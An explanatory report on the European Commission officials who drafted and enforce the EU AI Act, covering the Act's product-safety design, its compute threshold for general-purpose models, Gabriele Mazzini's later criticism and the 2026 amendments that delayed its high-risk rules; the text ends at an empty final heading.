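# The European Commission officials behind EU AI policy: Lucilla Sioli, Gabriele Mazzini, Juha Heikkilä and colleagues under Roberto Viola

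## Who worked on AI under Roberto Viola, and how was the work organised?

Since 2015, Roberto Viola has run the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the European Commission department responsible for digital policy. Its officials wrote the first draft of the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. The department includes the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products.

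Four officials under Viola appear most often in accounts of the Commission's AI work. Lucilla Sioli directs the AI Office. Kilian Gross headed the unit that drafted the AI Act, and Gabriele Mazzini led the drafting team. Juha Heikkilä ran robotics and AI funding before moving to international affairs.

### How the Commission works

The Commission, the EU's executive, is led by 27 commissioners, one from each member state, who normally serve for five years. National governments nominate them and the European Parliament votes on them as a group. Below them is a permanent civil service, and most of its policy departments are called directorates-general. A director-general, the department's most senior civil servant, runs each one. Each directorate-general is divided into directorates, led by directors, and each directorate is divided into units, led by heads of unit. The official staff directory,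 *EU Whoiswho* (Publications Office of the European Union, 2025), lists ten directorates in DG CNECT as of November 2025. One dealt with AI, and others dealt with telecoms networks, online platforms, data, media and cybersecurity.

With few exceptions, only the Commission may propose an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council of member states can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can decline. Once it has made one, Parliament and Council (the "co-legislators") amend and adopt it. Companies wanted more time before the rules on high-risk AI systems (those for sensitive uses such as recruitment) took effect. In an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), Sioli explained that the Commission could not grant this alone because the dates were part of the law. It would have to make a proposal to the co-legislators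 and decide the matter with them.

Civil servants study the options, draft the impact assessment and the legal text, and consult other departments. The responsible commissioner then decides whether to take the draft forward, and the commissioners adopt it collectively. Afterwards the officials explain and defend the text in negotiations with Parliament and Council, where they can influence much of the detail, although they never have a vote.

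Enforcement follows the same division. The AI Act gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission as a whole, and the AI Office exercises them as one of the Commission's directorates. The Office is not an independent agency with its own board, and a fine on a model provider is legally a Commission decision.

The civil servants usually stay longer than the commissioners they serve. Viola has worked under several commissioners for digital policy, including Günther Oettinger in 2015 and Thierry Breton, who held the post when the Commission proposed the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen has been the responsible commissioner since December 2024.

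### The officials

Viola is an electronic engineer who came to Brussels from telecoms regulation. According to the European Commission's official profile, *Roberto Viola* (2025), he worked at the European Space Agency from 1985 to 1999, in posts that included head of telecommunication and broadcasting satellite services. He then worked at the Italian communications regulator AGCOM, first as technical director and director of regulation and from 2005 to 2012 as secretary general. He also chaired European groups of telecoms and radio spectrum regulators. He joined DG CNECT as deputy director-general in 2012 and in 2015 took over the department, where AI has been one of many files.

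Sioli is an economist with doctorates from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, and has been a Commission civil servant since 1997. Before the AI Office existed, she was director for artificial intelligence and digital industry, heading Directorate A, the part of DG CNECT where the AI Act took shape. She has led the AI Office since June 2024.

Heikkilä worked on computational and corpus linguistics at the University of Helsinki, took a PhD at Cambridge and joined the Commission in 1998. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Juha Heikkilä*, he became head of the robotics and AI unit in 2014. The unit managed a public-private partnership in robotics, to which the Commission planned to contribute up to €700 million between 2014 and 2020. It also coordinated the Commission's other AI activities. A later biography, the OECD's *Juha Heikkilä*,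 describes him as an adviser who develops the international side of EU AI strategy. He probably became an adviser in 2020 or later, since that biography lists the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI among the unit's work.

Gross is a German lawyer. According to *Kilian Gross*, a conference biography from EBRAINS, he worked in the Commission's Legal Service and for five years in its energy department. From November 2015 he worked in Oettinger's cabinet, a commissioner's small personal staff, at first partly on digital files and mainly on anti-fraud policy and personnel. In January 2020 he became head of unit A/2, which developed and coordinated AI policy. He and his team drafted the proposal for the AI Act, followed the negotiations to the end and started on implementation. He also led the legal team for the European Chips Act, the EU's semiconductor law. He later became deputy director of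 the AI Office while still heading A/2. On 26 November 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported, in *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission*, that he had been promoted to director for enabling and emerging technologies, in charge of DG CNECT's Directorate C.

Mazzini joined the Commission in 2017 and became team leader for the AI Act in DG CNECT. A team leader coordinates colleagues on a file but ranks below a head of unit, so Mazzini reported to Gross, Gross to Sioli, and Sioli to Viola. Mazzini left in July 2024, weeks before the Act entered into force, and became a public critic of it.

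The remaining three officials are heads of unit. Cécile Huet runs the AI Office's work on research and robotics. Martin Bailey heads its unit for "AI for societal good". Matthieu Delescluse was appointed head of AI safety in December 2025; a month earlier he was acting head of the DG CNECT unit that coordinates research and deployment programmes.

Judging by their official biographies, the four best-known officials are career administrators trained in engineering, economics, linguistics and law. Heikkilä came closest to AI as a technical field, through his early research, and none of the four had worked at an AI company.

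### Directorate A before June 2024

Until June 2024, no directorate of DG CNECT dealt with AI alone. According to *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from the semiconductor conference organiser ISES Global, Directorate A made policy on both AI and semiconductors, including the AI Act and the Chips Act. It also coordinated the EU's strategy for bringing digital technology into industry and funded research and innovation in microelectronics, photonics, robotics and AI.

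The Commission's work on AI began with research funding. It had paid for a programme on cognitive systems, robotics and AI since 2004, well before anyone there was drafting an AI law. When AI became a political priority, the officials who already knew the field were largely those who awarded the grants. The OECD biography describes Heikkilä's unit as instrumental in the Commission's 2018 AI strategy and in the Coordinated Plan on AI, which aligned national efforts with it. The unit also contributed the "ecosystem of excellence", the half of the 2020 White Paper that covered research, investment and skills. The other half, the "ecosystem of trust", set out the case for regulation and led to the AI Act.

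The directorate that wrote the rules for AI was also trying to build up a European AI industry, and one director was responsible for both.

### The AI Office since June 2024

The 2024 reorganisation kept that arrangement but moved chips out of the directorate. A Commission decision of January 2024 legally established the AI Office. The Commission announced the Office's internal structure on 29 May, as the journalist Cynthia Kroet reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, and the structure took effect on 16 June. The Office was Directorate A with a new name, a narrower subject and the same director. It had five units and two adviser posts. By November 2025 the unit for microelectronics and photonics was in Directorate C, alongside supercomputing and quantum technology. Gross's promotion therefore put him in charge of carrying out the Chips Act he had helped to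 write.

Most of the AI Office's first heads of unit were in place from the start. According to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024), Gross headed the regulation unit, Huet robotics, Bailey societal good, and Małgorzata Nikowska innovation and policy coordination. The AI safety unit had no head, and the post of lead scientific adviser was vacant. By August 2025, the office had added a sixth unit, for health and life sciences.

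| Unit | Main work | Head in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A/1 Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research and development | Cécile Huet |
| A/2 AI Regulation and Compliance | Coordinates the application of the AI Act with member states; works on possible infringements | Kilian Gross |
| A/3 AI Safety | Identifies large-scale ("systemic") risks from the most capable general-purpose models; develops ways to test them | Lucilla Sioli (acting) |
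| A/4 AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Oversees the EU's AI strategy; promotes business uptake and supervised trials of new systems | Małgorzata Nikowska |
| A/5 AI for Societal Good | Runs projects with international partners, for example in weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Martin Bailey |
| A/6 AI in Health and Life Sciences | Supports the use of AI in medicine and biology | Saila Rinne |

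The two advisers work outside the units. The adviser for international affairs keeps in contact with foreign governments and other partners. According to the vacancy notice quoted by Euronews (2025), the lead scientific adviser would "lead the scientific approach on General-Purpose AI" across the Office and focus on testing and evaluating models with the safety unit.

By number of units, the AI Office does more to promote AI than to regulate it. In the CSIS interview, Sioli said that "at least three, four units out of six" worked on policy and on funding research and innovation. This matches the table, where only A/2 and A/3 deal mainly with rules and risks. But the number of units doesn't show how staff or money are divided, and enforcement could account for more than a third of either.

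One director both promotes AI and polices it, and these jobs can conflict. A strict decision against a European model developer, for example, would affect the kind of company the Office is trying to help grow. Sioli sees no tension between the two, calling innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin" because businesses and citizens will not use a technology they distrust. That is a reasonable argument for having rules, but a weaker one for giving both jobs to the same director. The arrangement does have a practical advantage, because the enforcers sit beside colleagues who know the research and the companies.

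In November 2025, Sioli reported to Thomas Skordas, the deputy director-general responsible for AI, emerging technologies and future networks, who reported to Viola.

### Who holds the posts in December 2026

Viola was still director-general on 1 October 2026, when *Tlc*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, quoted him on fibre networks. The latest dated source for Sioli's and Heikkilä's posts is the staff directory of 16 November 2025, which lists Sioli as director of the AI Office and Heikkilä as "Adviser for International Aspects of Artificial Intelligence". The European Commission's *European AI Office*, a web page from after 7 May 2026, lists the same six units and two adviser posts but no names.

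| Person | Posts | Latest dated confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Roberto Viola | Deputy director-general, 2012–2015; director-general since 2015 | 1 October 2026 |
| Lucilla Sioli | Director for AI and digital industry until June 2024; director of the AI Office since then | 16 November 2025 |
| Juha Heikkilä | Head of the robotics and AI unit from 2014; later adviser on international aspects of AI | 16 November 2025 |
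| Kilian Gross | Head of unit A/2 from January 2020; later also deputy director of the AI Office; then director of Directorate C | 26 November 2025 (appointment) |
| Gabriele Mazzini | At the Commission from 2017; team leader for the AI Act | Left in July 2024 |
| Cécile Huet | Head of unit A/1 in the AI Office since June 2024 | 16 November 2025 |
| Martin Bailey | Head of unit A/5 in the AI Office since June 2024 | 16 November 2025 |
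| Matthieu Delescluse | Head of unit A/3, AI safety | 19 December 2025 (appointment) |

Gross's successor at A/2 is harder to establish. The directory still listed him there ten days before the news of his promotion. The following month, Luca Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that a recent departure would bring further changes in the Office's leadership, but the report's public summary names no replacement.

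Bertuzzi also noted that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control, the study of how to prove that a system will behave as its designers intend. He works on systems whose behaviour is partly random, including autonomous ones. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* is undated, but it links the appointment to the start of enforcement under the AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

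## How did the team design the AI Act, and why does it resemble product-safety law?

The core of the AI Act works like EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. For such goods, the law sets general requirements, European standards bodies write the technical detail, and the manufacturer shows that a product complies before selling it. National authorities then monitor the market and can order a recall. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2025) trace the Act's core to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product-safety laws. Some parts of the Act do not fit this template, especially the rules on general-purpose models, which were added late.

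### From the 2018 strategy to the 2021 proposal

The Commission's AI policy grew out of its plans for a single digital market. The Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Artificial intelligence*, an overview of EU policy texts, begins with the Digital Single Market strategy in 2017. The AI strategy followed in April 2018. Heikkilä's unit helped shape it, and it dealt mainly with research funding, business uptake and skills. In it, the Commission promised an ethical and legal framework but no dedicated AI law.

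In June 2018 the Commission appointed an expert group of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and good data governance. The guidelines were voluntary, but the Commission later drew on them when it drafted the AI Act, which made these four requirements legal duties for high-risk systems.

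Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised in July 2019 to put forward AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. In February 2020, within that period, the Commission instead published a White Paper, which sets out policy options for comment. It proposed binding rules only for high-risk uses. An application would normally count as high-risk if it was used in a sensitive sector, such as health or transport, and in a way likely to cause significant harm. The Commission made an exception for recruitment, which it wanted to treat as high-risk in every sector.

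The public consultation drew more than 1,200 replies. Mazzini recalled in Brave's *The EU's AI Act*, a podcast interview from before the Act's adoption, that most companies and campaigners accepted that regulation would come and argued about what kind. Some wanted separate rules for each sector instead of one law for all. In the impact assessment, officials compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system. They chose binding rules for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for the rest. They also replaced the White Paper's two-part test with a list of uses. The Commission adopted the proposal in April 2021.

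### Who wrote the proposal?

When Mazzini joined the Commission in 2017, he first worked on liability law, studying who should pay when a connected device or a robot causes harm. He then spent several months of weekends writing papers on how AI affected other fields, including privacy, product safety and consumer protection. He believes this is why he got the job of working on the regulation.

According to the Brave interview, Mazzini shut himself in at home for about two weeks and worked out the structure of the whole Act. Others in the Commission checked that the concepts were sound. He then divided the drafting with "a couple of other colleagues" and kept the text consistent. Engineers from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, explained the technology to him.

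Interviewers usually call Mazzini the "architect and lead author" of the Act, while Gross's conference biography credits Gross and his team with the drafting. Both can be true, because Gross headed the unit and was responsible for its work, while Mazzini planned the structure and coordinated the writing. But Mazzini is the only source for the story of the two weeks, and much of the content came from elsewhere, since the expert group had listed the requirements and the product-safety template was about a decade old. "Lead author" therefore fits the evidence better than "the person that wrote it", the phrase in the headline of Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an investor's interview with Mazzini.

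### The design as Mazzini explains it

In *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, a 2024 interview with Samila for the business school IESE, Mazzini said the Commission wanted one set of rules so that goods and services could circulate freely within the EU. Otherwise, a developer might face different requirements in Germany, France and Italy. Because companies use AI in almost every sector, the drafters wrote a single law that applies across sectors.

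The team also chose to regulate uses rather than the technology, partly because the technology changes faster than legislators can write laws. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk ones under strict conditions. For some others it requires only disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most remaining uses carry few or no new duties.

These tiers are less systematic than the term "risk-based" suggests. Kaminski and Selbst trace almost all the bans to particular news stories, such as the one about Clearview AI, a company that collected photos from the internet for facial recognition. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers argues that important provisions are not truly risk-based, but that the Act contains the tools to correct this.

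For high-risk systems, the provider (usually the developer) must meet the requirements before sale. Mazzini contrasts this with the United States, where companies can release products more freely and courts deal with harm afterwards. He accepts that the European approach may constrain innovation in order to prevent some harms.

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, the technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For instance, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no percentage. A company that follows a relevant standard is legally presumed to comply. In the Samila interview, Mazzini defended this approach as a way to keep the law stable while engineers continue to develop solutions.

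Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law around a soft interior. Their main objection is that private standards bodies will make decisions about fundamental rights, in which they have little expertise. These bodies may have to decide, for example, how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable, which is not only an engineering question. However, the Commission can reject an inadequate standard and write its own specifications, and public authorities oversee standard-setting more closely in the EU than in the United States.

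### A worked example: recruitment software

Suppose a company develops software that reads job applications, scores the applicants and gives employers a ranked list. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, and following Kaminski and Selbst's account of it, the company would go through these steps:

1. It checks the list of banned practices. Ranking applicants is legal. A tool that inferred employees' emotions at work would be illegal, except for medical or safety purposes.
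2. It consults Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses in eight areas. Employment is one of the areas and explicitly includes recruitment, so the software is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
3. It considers the exemption. A provider can decide that a listed system poses no significant risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that merely converted applications into one file format might qualify. The ranking tool does not, because it profiles people, and the exemption never covers profiling.
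4. It makes the software meet the requirements. The company has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, record the system's activity automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people whom employers will assess. If the data came from firms that had mostly hired men, the company would have to look for the resulting bias and correct it.
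5. It carries out the conformity assessment itself. It verifies that it has a quality management system, that its documents demonstrate compliance and that it has a plan for monitoring the software after sale. No outside body has to approve any of this.
6. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (the symbol found on toys and electrical goods), registers the software in an EU database and can then sell it.

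The employer has lighter duties. It must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, normally keep the logs for at least six months, and tell its workers and the applicants that it is using the system. If something goes wrong, a national authority can examine the documents and training data and order the company to fix or withdraw the software.

The self-assessment in step 5 is the most disputed part. A medical device that contains AI goes through the outside checks that medical-device law already requires, whereas a developer of hiring software certifies its own work. Kaminski and Selbst argue that, in practice, the Act gives health and safety priority over fundamental rights. European data protection authorities had called for outside checks on high-risk systems and failed to get them into the law.

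Mazzini still thinks hiring belongs on the list of high-risk uses. In his interview with Spence, he cited Amazon's experience with a biased hiring system as a reason. He was less sure that the same general requirements would suit every high-risk use, or that small companies could meet them without finished standards.

### How general-purpose models came in

The 2021 proposal defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate text and images, and it required labels on deepfakes, but it had no rules for the models underlying those systems. Mazzini told Brave that the drafters were thinking of a finished product with an intended purpose. A manufacturer could take components from anywhere, including open-source models, and would be responsible for the whole product.

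OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council adopted its position on the Act that December, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, adding rules for the AI models themselves. These rules departed from the law's original template, because a model that can draft a contract, write code or answer medical questions has no single purpose that determines its risk. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2023, and Parliament and the Council completed adoption in May 2024.

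The deal created two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must meet copyright duties. Unless their models are open-source, they must also document them for the authorities and give information to the companies that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also assess and manage that risk, even if the models are open-source.

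Negotiators then needed a way to tell the tiers apart, and according to Mazzini they needed it "very quickly". They chose the amount of computation used in training. Mazzini told Samila that it was the only somewhat clear criterion available, and that it combined model size and the amount of training data. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also used computation, which he said "played a key role in our thinking". The order's main reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU set its threshold at a tenth of that, 10²⁵.

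A standard rule of thumb shows what this means:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust that parameter.

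| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below the line |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Just above it |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Well above it |

A model can therefore cross the threshold because it is larger or because it trains on more data. Companies can estimate the computation before training begins, which makes the measure convenient for a regulator. But computation measures what goes into a model and only roughly indicates what the model can do. As training methods improve, a newer model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it.

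The co-legislators partly allowed for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds listed in an annex. Mazzini considered the power to update the threshold "crucial", because a model that seemed large two years earlier no longer did.

### Did the directorate's organisation shape the law?

The Commission's department for the digital market drafted the Act through a directorate that also funded AI research and promoted business uptake. Its officials may well have treated AI mainly as a product that Europe should make and sell safely. The text is consistent with this, since Article 1 gives the uptake of trustworthy AI equal standing with the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst suggest that the EU may have passed the first comprehensive AI law to try to win a larger share of the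 world market.

Academic studies support the link between the Act and the single market, but they offer less evidence about the directorate's role. Krarup and Horst (2023), in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, counted about 1,500 official EU documents that mentioned AI between 1977 and 2021 and read 27 of them closely. They concluded that single-market integration was a "structuring principle" of EU regulation on AI. The documents presented free competition and ethical AI as aims that reinforced each other, much as Sioli does. However, this thinking was present throughout EU policy, so it cannot have originated in one directorate.

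For *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, Paul (2024) analysed documents and interviewed policy experts at the Commission and in the expert group, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*. She found that the Commission used the language of risk to build a competitive European market. By banning some uses and controlling others, it could market European AI as trustworthy. Her explanation is about the Commission's economic strategy, which a different directorate might also have followed.

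The EU's legal powers are the simplest rival explanation for the Act's resemblance to product-safety law. The EU can legislate only where the treaties allow it, and Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national rules to support the internal market. In its response to the draft Act, the University of Aberdeen identified such harmonisation as the main justification for the proposal. Any department writing the Act would have had to present much of it as market regulation.

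But Article 114 does not require a product-safety law. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis and also came from DG CNECT, yet it puts continuing duties on platforms and has no conformity assessment before sale. The treaty and the department therefore don't fully explain why the AI Act took the form it did.

Existing product law explains the Act's form better. Machinery, lifts and medical devices already fell under EU safety rules, and manufacturers were starting to put AI into them. A drafter who extended the same system to hiring software could use familiar procedures, standards bodies and national authorities. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) discuss "institutional path dependence", the tendency of institutions to keep using the tools they have. They draw on the law and legal scholarship, mainly to show why product safety and fundamental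 rights combine badly. The Commission's department for the internal market and industry, not DG CNECT, is responsible for the product-safety template. Mazzini's early work on harm from robots and connected devices may also have made a product framework seem natural to him.

Politics explains other features of the Act. Von der Leyen's promise helps explain why there was a law and why work on it began when it did, but she had not specified a product-safety law. Other Commission departments could object when the draft circulated, although Mazzini says little in his interviews about what they changed. Parliament and the Council added the rules for general-purpose models, and Parliament pressed for the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, which was not in the Commission's proposal. Directorate A's structure cannot explain these additions, even though its officials advised the negotiators.

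The best evidence that the drafting department influenced the AI Act is the 2021 proposal's omission of the people whom AI systems affect. Data protection authorities complained at the time that the proposal made no reference to them, and called this "a blind spot". By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Commission's justice department drafted, lets individuals complain to an authority and go to court. A justice department might well have designed the AI Act around people such as rejected job applicants rather than around software companies. But there was also a legal argument for the omission, which was that the GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protected these people, so the new law could concentrate on the product. The directorate's market role probably made this argument easier to accept, but any department could have used the product-safety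 template, and the studies by Paul and by Krarup and Horst give no reason to think that only this one would have chosen it.

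## Why did Mazzini turn against the law, and how do its defenders answer?

Gabriele Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024, and by September 2025 he wanted the EU to stop the AI Act or change it substantially. He objected that politicians had rushed the final text, that one law covered too many sectors, that small companies got too little relief and that some bans were too rigid. Lucilla Sioli, his former director, argues that people will use AI only if they trust it, and that the Act helps create that trust. In 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk rules and simplified parts of the Act, which addressed some of Mazzini's complaints.

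### How his public position changed

In his conversations with Samila on 21 June and 1 July 2024, Mazzini mostly defended the Act. He thought Europe had a first-mover advantage, because any company that wanted to sell in its large market would have to follow the rules. His main doubt was about small companies, where he was "not sure we managed to find the proper balance".

Mazzini quit the Commission in July 2024 because of concerns about the Act's implementation and its possible effect on European competitiveness, according to the show notes for SHIFT's *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2025), a podcast interview that first ran in 2024. If this summary, written by the producers rather than Mazzini, is accurate, his views probably changed less than his public statements did, because serving officials rarely attack a law that their own department is about to enforce.

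By spring 2025 Mazzini was openly critical of the Act. He told Spence in March that it was "perhaps too broad", and in April that the EU's model had become too complex, rigid and bureaucratic to adjust. But he still believed in regulating AI. In August he gave a talk in Zurich titled *EU AI Act – a model to follow?*

Mazzini went further in an interview with the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung on 12 September 2025. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an article critical of the Act, quotes the interview in English. He now doubted "whether AI technology should be regulated at all" and said it would have been better to close specific legal gaps. He wanted the EU to halt the Act and undo the parts that already apply, or change it substantially. His view of the 2026 amendments is unclear.

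### The rush after ChatGPT

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Council was about a week from settling its position on the Act. In Silicon Continent's account of the interview, Mazzini blamed the "enormous time pressure" that followed and the "apocalyptic scenarios" circulating at the time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, raised the possibility of human extinction in a speech that September. Parliament's and the Commission's terms were due to end in 2024, and Mazzini said everyone was keen to pass a law fast. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models without rethinking the older risk categories.

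The hurried choice of a computing threshold fits this account, but the high-risk rules do not, because they were already in the 2021 proposal that Mazzini's own team drafted. Silicon Continent makes this objection while agreeing with him that the law is bad. Erixon does the same in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, and sees deeper problems in the Act's basic legal concepts and in its attempt to protect rights through a law about one technology.

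Mazzini had given Spence another explanation, which accounts for more of the law's text. He said Parliament and the Council each had their own priorities and kept adding obligations instead of refining existing ones. He also complained that some policymakers could not tell automation from intelligence, while others focused on extreme, hypothetical risks.

Mazzini's complaint about the legislative process is stronger than his suggestion that alarmism drove it. Legislators can write bad rules in a hurry even when the danger is real. Worries about advanced AI have also lasted beyond the months after ChatGPT's release. In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that recent incidents involving AI agents had intensified the debate over who is responsible when a system causes harm, including during testing.

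### One law for every sector

In April 2025 Mazzini advised starting sector by sector. He would have picked a few clearly defined high-risk uses, built a working system of supervision around them and expanded it with experience. He argued that a law for every industry, like the one he had designed, was hard to write precisely and inevitably ended up too broad.

Silicon Continent describes an American entrepreneur who was building software that works out what each child has not yet understood and adapts the lessons to it. The Act treats such software as high-risk because it evaluates and steers learning, and the entrepreneur said he would stay out of the European market. This is one anecdote, and he seems to have overstated his case by saying that such a product would soon be illegal. The Act allows high-risk educational software that meets its requirements, though it would ban a feature that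 inferred pupils' emotions.

*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) provides broader but still limited evidence from 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 stakeholders. Participants' views ranged from broad support for the Act's aims to concerns about how it would work in practice, and the rules on human oversight were a recurring worry. The study can't show how common each view is, because the researchers chose participants to capture a range of opinions.

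The case for a single law is strongest where no suitable sector law exists. Medical devices had their own safety checks long before the AI Act, but hiring software did not. Under sector-by-sector legislation, job applicants would have had to wait for the EU to pass a law on recruitment. Mazzini accepts that a sectoral approach would also have needed strong coordination between regulators.

### Small companies

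The Act gave small companies some help from the start, including simpler documentation, lower fees for conformity assessments and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test systems under an authority's supervision. Mazzini considers this too little. He wanted companies below a certain size to be exempt from some rules until they grew.

Size also matters, he told Samila, because a European start-up must follow the rules in its home market from its first sale. The same rules apply to foreign companies, but an American competitor can grow at home first and enter Europe once it can afford the lawyers.

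One objection is that a small company can do serious harm, which Mazzini concedes. A biased hiring tool harms a rejected applicant just as much when it comes from a firm of ten people. A size exemption would also be inconsistent with a law that sorts systems by the risk of their use. Mazzini could answer that he proposed lighter duties, which could still leave some in place. But how much protection people would lose depends on which duties he would drop, and he has not said.

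### Rigid bans

Mazzini's main example here is the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. He told Spence that the technology could help teachers keep pupils engaged and personalise lessons, and that EU data protection law already restricted profiling. He would have preferred safeguards that regulators could adapt.

Mazzini accepts that the concerns about privacy and accuracy are valid. Supporters of the ban can add that pupils and employees are poorly placed to refuse. A teacher or manager who relies on a wrong reading of someone's face can do harm that a disclosure notice won't prevent. The ban's exception for medical and safety purposes also leaves room for some of the mental-health uses he has in mind. His objection is stronger for educational tools that pupils use voluntarily and whose results no teacher sees.

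His second example is the ban on using biometric data, such as facial images, to infer characteristics like race or political orientation. He argued that a developer might need to identify race to find out whether a system treats one group worse than another. But the Act exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so the ban is less absolute than he suggested.

### Sioli's defence

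Sioli answered the general charge of overregulation in her August 2025 interview with CSIS, about two weeks before Mazzini's Swiss interview. She made four claims, some better supported than others.

Sioli argued that trust leads to adoption, so regulation supports innovation. Mazzini has made the same case in EY's undated profile, *Gabriele Mazzini*, and he told Spence that the theory was compelling and might prove true. Neither offered data. Sioli cited more than 76 expressions of interest in building "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models, as a sign that companies understood the Act and still wanted to invest. But expressions of interest don't commit companies to invest, and governments were offering to pay part of the cost. The interest shows demand for computing power but is weak evidence that the Act makes anyone trust AI.

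Sioli also said that about 90 percent of the AI market is not regulated. She gave no source and did not say whether she meant 90 percent of products, users or sales. The figure is a plausible rough estimate because the Act places few duties on most uses. Even if it is right, companies in the other 10 percent could still find their duties too heavy.

Her third claim was that without the Act, Europe might have had 27 national AI laws. Nobody can test this directly, although preventing such a split was the Act's main legal justification. It is a good argument for EU rules over national ones, but not against Mazzini's position, since the EU could also have passed separate laws for separate sectors. A single law also doesn't guarantee uniform treatment, because national authorities enforce most of the Act. Mazzini told Samila that some might be stricter than others, though they coordinate and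 the Commission can settle conflicts.

Finally, Sioli attributed Europe's lag in AI to fragmented markets, especially for labour and capital, which made it harder for companies to grow into large platforms with the data and cloud computing that AI developers need. The timing partly supports her. Silicon Continent counts 40 large foundation models from American companies in 2024, 15 from Chinese companies and three from the EU. None of the Act's duties applied until February 2025. Companies may have held back in anticipation of them, but the big American platforms were dominant long before anyone proposed the Act. Erixon, a critic of the Act, also suspects that changing only the Act would make little difference. He blames the accumulation of EU data and digital laws, which Sioli did not discuss.

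### The delay and simplification of 2025–2026

In September 2024, Roberto Viola told Armangau that the Act was very comprehensive and that the EU needed no additional AI regulation (*AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*). He said the priority "for the time being" was to enforce existing rules.

A year later the high-risk rules were in trouble because the technical standards were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). On 16 September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, joined the calls for a pause and described the Act as a "source of uncertainty" (Nugent, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*, 2025).

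The Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a deal in early May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

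Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's guide, sets out the new timetable:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
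| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | New rule | 2 December 2026 |

The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It covers systems built to produce such material, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce it and whose providers have not taken reasonable precautions.

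Viola's view that Europe needed no further AI rules has therefore only partly held. Jahangir also reports renewed calls for a law on liability for harm caused by AI, after the Commission withdrew an earlier proposal.

### Which of Mazzini's complaints did the EU meet?

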